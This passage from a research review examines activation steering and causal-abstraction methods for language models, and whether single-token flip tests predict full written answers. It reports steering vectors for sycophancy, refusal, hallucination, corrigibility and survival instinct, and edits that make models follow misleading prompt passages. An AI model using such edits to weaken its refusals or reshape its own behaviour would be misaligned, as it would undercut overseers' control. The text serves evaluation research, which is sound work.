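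The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether training could find one. They used reversible neural networks as the maps and tested them on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On indirect object identification, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. Maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. Accuracy was lower there than in the untrained versions of the same models.

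### What limits on the map restore

Linear maps gave a more sensible pattern. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training and was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even long before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Restricting the map helps because a restricted map is less able to solve the task itself.

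Restricting the maps to linear ones is justified only if the model stores the information linearly. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that some concepts are not stored that way, and say they have no formal argument for choosing how complex a map should be. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

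They also stress generalisation. Their theorem doesn't imply that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned map passed on new sentences when their names had appeared in training but failed when the names were new, so the usual random split was too easy a test.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the general approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which hold that almost any physical system runs any program if the definition is loose enough. They accept that an unrestricted map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives real control over the output. But this doesn't make the algorithm a good explanation, which should predict what the system will do in untested cases. A map that doesn't reflect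 how the network works is unlikely to do that.

They also list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong about the thing. A flip can succeed even if the state meets none of these conditions. Fort's edited activations, for example, carried no information about the random targets before the edit. The last condition suggests a test that needs no edit, which is to check whether the state often has the value that matches the wrong answer when the model answers incorrectly, as it should if it represents the answer.

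Limiting the map to linear functions is not a complete safeguard either. Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map to support a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". The map worked in Pythia-1b, which handles normal agreement well. They call the result a parasite feature.

A two-number example shows how this can happen. Let an activation be (g, s), where g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model never uses g. It outputs "are" if s is positive and "is" if s is negative. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for each. Now take the linear map (g, s) → (g, s − g), and swap the first entry:

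| Base | Source | Base after map | After swap | Reversed to (g, s) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | are |
| woman | man | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | is |

Both swaps give the verb that the false rule predicts. The map holds s − g fixed, so changing g also changes s. The link between gender and the verb exists only in the map.

The same method found a more plausible feature in Llama-3.1-8B, for carrying a one in two-digit addition. For 27 + 64, successfully swapping in the feature's value from a sum with no carry changes the answer from 91 to 81. Removing the two dimensions the map found lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore seems hardly to need those two dimensions, although other parts may have compensated for their loss.

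They also plotted the model's output at each point in the two dimensions. For normal subject–verb agreement, activations from singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. For the parasite features, all the natural activations lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

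### Controls for a claim about location

A study that claims to have found where a model stores its answer should also edit random places. These should match the chosen place in type and number of parameters, and preferably in layer, since layer explained so much of the variation in Hase and colleagues' results. If the chosen place is no better than the others, its chance of beating all k random places is 1/(k + 1). The study therefore needs at least 19 random places to reach the usual 5% threshold.

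Each place needs equal optimisation effort, including the same training data and the same search over learning rates and strengths. Otherwise a difference between places may only reflect a difference between edits, as happened with the truthfulness heads. Once the effort is equal, researchers can compare the places at the lowest strength that flips each item.

Random directions at the chosen place test whether any push of that size would flip the answer. They are easy to beat because, in an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so little of it points in the useful direction. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found random vectors too weak a baseline and used shuffled versions of the model's own representations instead. Subtracting the real representations lowered accuracy by 2.9% more, on average, than subtracting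 the shuffled ones.

Random vectors can help set a limit on steering strength. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), random vectors sometimes changed "Yes" to "No" and a count of 1 to 0, but they needed larger strengths than the task-specific vectors. An edit might produce these changes just by destroying information, so the researchers kept all other edits below the strength at which random vectors began to succeed.

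Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of a result the search alone can produce. Flip rates on the untrained copy are hard to interpret, because it scores the two names almost equally and a tiny edit may reverse their order. Requiring the new answer to win by a set margin makes the comparison fairer. Checkpoints saved during training are even more informative, because if an edit works equally well before and after the model learns the task, its success can't depend on what the model learned.

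The test items should differ from the training items in whatever the edit could have memorised. Indirect object identification needs new names, and the capital task needs new countries and new wording.

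## Whether a token flip carries over to full answers and behaviour

An edit can pass all these controls and still leave a user with the old answer, because a flip test scores a single prediction and the user reads a whole response. Let p′(t) be the probability that the edited model starts its response with token t, and let q(t) be the probability that a response starting with t ends up giving the correct answer. Then

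P(correct written answer) = Σ p′(t) q(t)

The sum is over the whole vocabulary. A flip test compares two of the p′ values and measures none of the q values.

### From the first token to the written answer

The model may start with neither answer token. After Edit B in the Warsaw example, it starts with "the" more than 99.9% of the time, so the chance that the response names Warsaw is almost exactly q("the"). If only one in ten responses that start with "the" names Warsaw, the user gets the right answer about 10% of the time, even though the edit counts as a successful flip. A chat model can also start with neither token even when an edit hasn't damaged it, by opening with "Sure" or declining to answer.

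The first token of a response can also match an answer option without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches option A but is only the English article.

Finally, later tokens can undo the change. A model might write "Warsaw is the usual answer, but the text above says London". How likely this is depends partly on which positions are edited. If the operator edits only the last token of the prompt, later positions can read the altered activation through attention, but their own activations are not edited directly. Editing every position continues the steering throughout the answer, along with any damage it causes.

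### How often first tokens and written answers disagree

According to *Look at the Text* (2024), scoring the first token was a sensible default for older models because they followed instructions poorly and their free text was hard to interpret. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the method on chat models by comparing the option with the most probable first token against the option that a trained classifier found in the written response.

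On 414 opinion questions, the token-level answer and the full answer disagreed up to 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B-Chat, partly because the model often refused to answer. The rate for the 70-billion-parameter version was 13.3%. On MMLU, the disagreement was 51.4% for the smaller model and 13.2% for the larger one, and three models from the Mistral family ranged from 9.0% to 15.1%.

In the same paper, when the prompt included a sample answer reading "Answer: C", C had the highest first-token score for Llama-2-70B-Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options. A steering vector built from answer letters could similarly change the letter without changing the opinion.

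These models were unedited, and a mismatch doesn't necessarily make a flip rate inaccurate. If the first token and the text agree both before and after an edit, the answer changes in both or in neither. The two flip rates can differ by at most the sum of the mismatch rates before and after the edit. If the mismatch rate is 9% both times, a token flip rate of 60% means a text flip rate between 42% and 78%. If it is 51.4% both times, the text flip rate could be anything. The edit may raise the mismatch rate, so researchers need to measure it again with the edit on.

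Much of the mismatch comes from formatting, which is easy to fix. Cappelletti and colleagues put a fixed phrase such as "The correct option is:" at the start of the model's response and scored the next token. This raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models tested by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. The scores often matched those obtained by having another model read full responses, and took much less computation.

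The "A:" at the end of the country-capital prompt serves a similar purpose. But a prefix like this also limits the test to measuring which answer the model gives once it is already answering in that form. In ordinary use, the model may hedge or refuse instead.

### Four requirements for a steering test

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, raised the problem for steering in October 2024. They wanted an evaluation to

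- test open-ended generation, in contexts close to the intended use
- take account of how confident the model is in the tokens it produces
- allow comparisons between different behaviours
- compare the edited model with an informative baseline

Their main example used a vector for corrigibility, here a willingness to accept changes to one's own programming. They added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and asked the model to authorise a more formal tone. With the options "Yes" and "No" in the prompt, the model chose "Yes". Without them, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". This single prompt shows that the two formats can give different results, but not how often they do.

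In a second example, by contrast, the effect of steering showed in the token probabilities but not in the written answer. They steered the same model toward short-sighted choices and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The prompt ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter option", the far-sighted choice. But "immediate" was as likely as "latter", with a probability of 0.39 each, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16. With sampling, the model would have started a short-sighted answer more often than not.

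Pres and colleagues' own pipeline uses 50 prompts per behaviour, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that opposes it. It reports the change in log-likelihood separately for each type of continuation. On the items where the unedited model's preference was weakest, the short-sightedness vector lowered the rescaled score of the short-sighted continuations by 0.02 and that of the far-sighted ones by 0.05. A test based on the difference between the two scores would have recorded a gain of 0.03, even though the short-sighted text had become less likely. The same fault lets Edit B pass. However, GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the pipeline doesn't show whether Llama would write anything like them and only partly meets the first requirement.

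*Where to Steer* (2026) also scores whole responses, by adding up the token log-probabilities of the positive response and subtracting the same sum for the negative one. Length can distort this score. If an edit lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1, a positive response of 10 tokens loses 1 and a negative response of 30 tokens loses 3. The score rises by 2, even though the edit made both responses less likely.

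### Newer comparisons of the two formats

Raj ran one of the most direct tests in November 2026, using edits chosen by their effect on two-option questions. With the budget set at 3 percentage points, four models answered 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model that was not told which edit was active scored each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

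| Behaviour | Steered away | No edit | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering carried over to full answers in both directions for sycophancy but in only one for refusal. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score by about the same amount, as one would expect if the edits mostly made the answers worse. Yet the same hallucination vectors had moved answers the intended way in seven of eight conditions on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, so they transferred better to new questions than to a new format.

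Of Raj's 288 sets of three responses, 12, all from Llama-3.1-8B, contained a response that was still going after 4,096 tokens. Raj left these sets out before judging, so the table omits some of the worst outcomes.

Multiple-choice tests can also understate side effects. Raj chose these edits to stay within the budget on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On 64 maths problems that required a written solution, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions.

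Part of the difficulty may come from how researchers build the vectors. Raj used vectors derived from multiple-choice answers, as did Pres and colleagues. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026) built separate vectors for open-ended text. They instructed a model to show a behaviour or its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations over the two sets of responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering at the best layer raised Gemma-2-9B's hallucination score from 0.28 to 1.00 and Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy score from 0.39 to 0.89. Qwen3.5-9B's survival instinct score rose only from 0.39 to 0.45. The studies also used different prompts and judges, so I wouldn't attribute the whole difference to the vectors.

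Hundia and colleagues then asked which multiple-choice findings also hold in open text. They chose layers by how well the two sets of training activations separate along the steering vector. In multiple choice, the best of the three top-ranked layers achieved a median of 97% of the largest possible gain. In open text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector.

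In multiple choice, for three of the five behaviours, checking which side of the midpoint an individual answer's activation fell on indicated almost perfectly whether that answer showed the behaviour. The same check gave inconsistent results in open text. Hundia and colleagues point out that multiple choice is easier to characterise because it has a small set of answers, a single token to read and no drift over a long response.

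Steering can control some properties of longer text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used it to reliably change the sentiment, topic and readability of summaries written by 13 models. Above a steering strength of about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the steering direction, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Prompting harmed quality less but gave weaker control in the smaller models. Combining the two at moderate strengths gave the best balance of control and quality.

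Steering may change the style of the text even when it produces the intended behaviour. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose a layer by the slope of the logit difference, the score that Tan and colleagues introduced. They then had a language model rate the written responses on 15 properties, such as formality, contradiction and use of evidence. Across three models and 11 datasets, the shift was significant in 424 of 495 tests, though with so many responses even a small shift can be significant. Perplexity would have missed most of these changes, since its correlation with any of the ratings was at most 0.38.

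For six of the properties, Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector to counter the shift. They report that this reversed about 78% of the shifts they targeted and preserved the intended behaviour in about 93% of responses. They counted the behaviour as preserved if the logit difference kept its sign, so the 93% figure measures the choice between two options. The written responses could have kept the behaviour more or less often.

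### Scoring generated text with AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a larger benchmark that scores steering by what the model writes. Its 500 concepts per setting include items such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, the steered model responds to ten ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens. A language model gives every response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

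score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The combined score is zero if any part is zero, so a fluent response full of bridges that ignores the instruction gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five of the instructions and reported scores on the other five.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 |
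| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 |

Simply asking for the concept worked best. Among the steering methods, a plain difference of means beat sparse autoencoder features, which take far more computation to train. The supervised steering vector came last even though its training directly raises the probability of whole responses that contain the concept. High probability for good text in training evidently didn't ensure good text when the model wrote for itself. (Its length may also have been a problem, since Wu and colleagues fixed the length of the other learned directions but not this one.)

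*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a method that beats the strongest earlier steering baseline on this benchmark by 0.28 to 0.32, but prompting still does best. The task suits prompting, because a chat model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures. Steering also cut the coherence score to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

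### When the gain does not reach another model

In some models, a steering method has no effect that could carry over to text. Da Silva and colleagues tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads, recorded while the model processes such examples, and a task vector copies a whole hidden state. If they work, the model should give antonyms or translate words without examples in the prompt.

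The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which each method exceeded a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

| Method | Over 50% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors did not exceed 90% of the five-example accuracy in about half of the combinations. These figures are generous to function vectors because Da Silva and colleagues always kept the highest score from their search.

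The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia-6.9B. None of the other eight models improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

All of these scores come from token probabilities, so the study doesn't test whether the gains carry over to written answers. It also shows that flip rates from one or two models do little to predict the rate in another.

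### Following the prompt when the prompt is misleading

Moving from tokens to written answers does not remove the need for varied prompts. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to follow a passage in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. On the Warsaw prompt, the wanted answer would be "London". The researchers checked three kinds of specificity, meaning that the edit changes only what it should:

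- general specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities
- control specificity: it keeps a closely related ability, here answering from memory when the prompt has no passage
- robust specificity: it keeps that related ability in harder conditions, here when the passage is on a similar topic but doesn't answer the question

For example, the question might ask who won a basketball championship in 1994, while the passage names the 1996 winner. The model should ignore the passage and answer from memory.

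The five methods tested were difference of means, linear probes, supervised steering vectors, ReFT-r1 and partial orthogonalisation. Partial orthogonalisation is meant to remove the part of the steering direction that overlaps with the ability to be kept. Four models wrote out their answers, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched the expected one. The table gives the range of changes across the five methods.

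| Model | Follows a contradicting passage | Correct with no passage | Correct with a distracting passage | Unedited accuracy with a distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.17 to +0.22 | −0.06 to +0.03 | −0.25 to −0.21 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.21 to +0.27 | −0.03 to +0.05 | −0.24 to −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.08 to +0.15 | −0.07 to 0.00 | −0.18 to −0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.08 to +0.14 | −0.04 to +0.02 | −0.13 to −0.10 | 0.14 |

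Every method made every model follow contradicting passages more often. Control specificity dropped by a statistically significant amount in only two of the 20 combinations. General abilities were mostly preserved, but the supervised steering vector cut Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy by 27 points.

Robust specificity failed in all 20 combinations. Some of the models started with low accuracy, so the losses are worse than they first appear. Qwen's accuracy with a distracting passage, for example, fell from 0.25 to between 0.01 and 0.08. The edits seem to have taught the models to use any passage they were given, relevant or not, even though Goyal and Daumé included training examples without a passage to protect the models' use of memory. In their refusal experiments, behaviour similarly held on most ordinary test prompts but became less reliable on adversarial ones.

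This fault appeared in written answers only after the distracting passages were added, and a token test could have found it just as well. For the capital task, an experimenter could put "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon" before the question about Poland and check whether the edit raises Lisbon's logit above Warsaw's.

### The case for testing single tokens

Token tests take far less compute than tests of full answers. One setting of AxBench has 500 concepts, ten instructions and 14 strengths, so testing each steering method means generating 70,000 responses, or up to 9 million tokens, and collecting 210,000 ratings. A flip test of the same size needs 70,000 forward passes and no ratings, so researchers can compare many more layers, strengths and random controls.

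Logit measurements are exact because the logits follow directly from the prompt and the edit, whereas a judge model adds errors. Adarsh and colleagues started with 26 properties of text and dropped 11 because their judge and a human annotator agreed too little. For 12 of the 15 they kept, agreement averaged 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

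For a narrow hypothesis, a longer response may only add noise. If the claim is that an attention head carries the name "Anne" to the end of the sentence, the next token is the right thing to measure. Token probabilities can also show differences that don't appear in the text, as with the choice of car. Likewise, the slight remaining advantage of the truthfulness heads in Wang and Veitch's study appeared only in multiple-choice scores.

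A claim about what users will see has to be tested on written answers, but scoring them doesn't always require a judge. In the capital task, the experimenter can have the model write a sentence and then search the text for the two cities, as Yu and colleagues did. A practical approach is to choose the edit using token scores, fix its settings, and then generate answers to a random sample of new prompts with and without the edit. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on each mismatch rate is at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to tell whether the token flip rate is a reasonable guide to the text.
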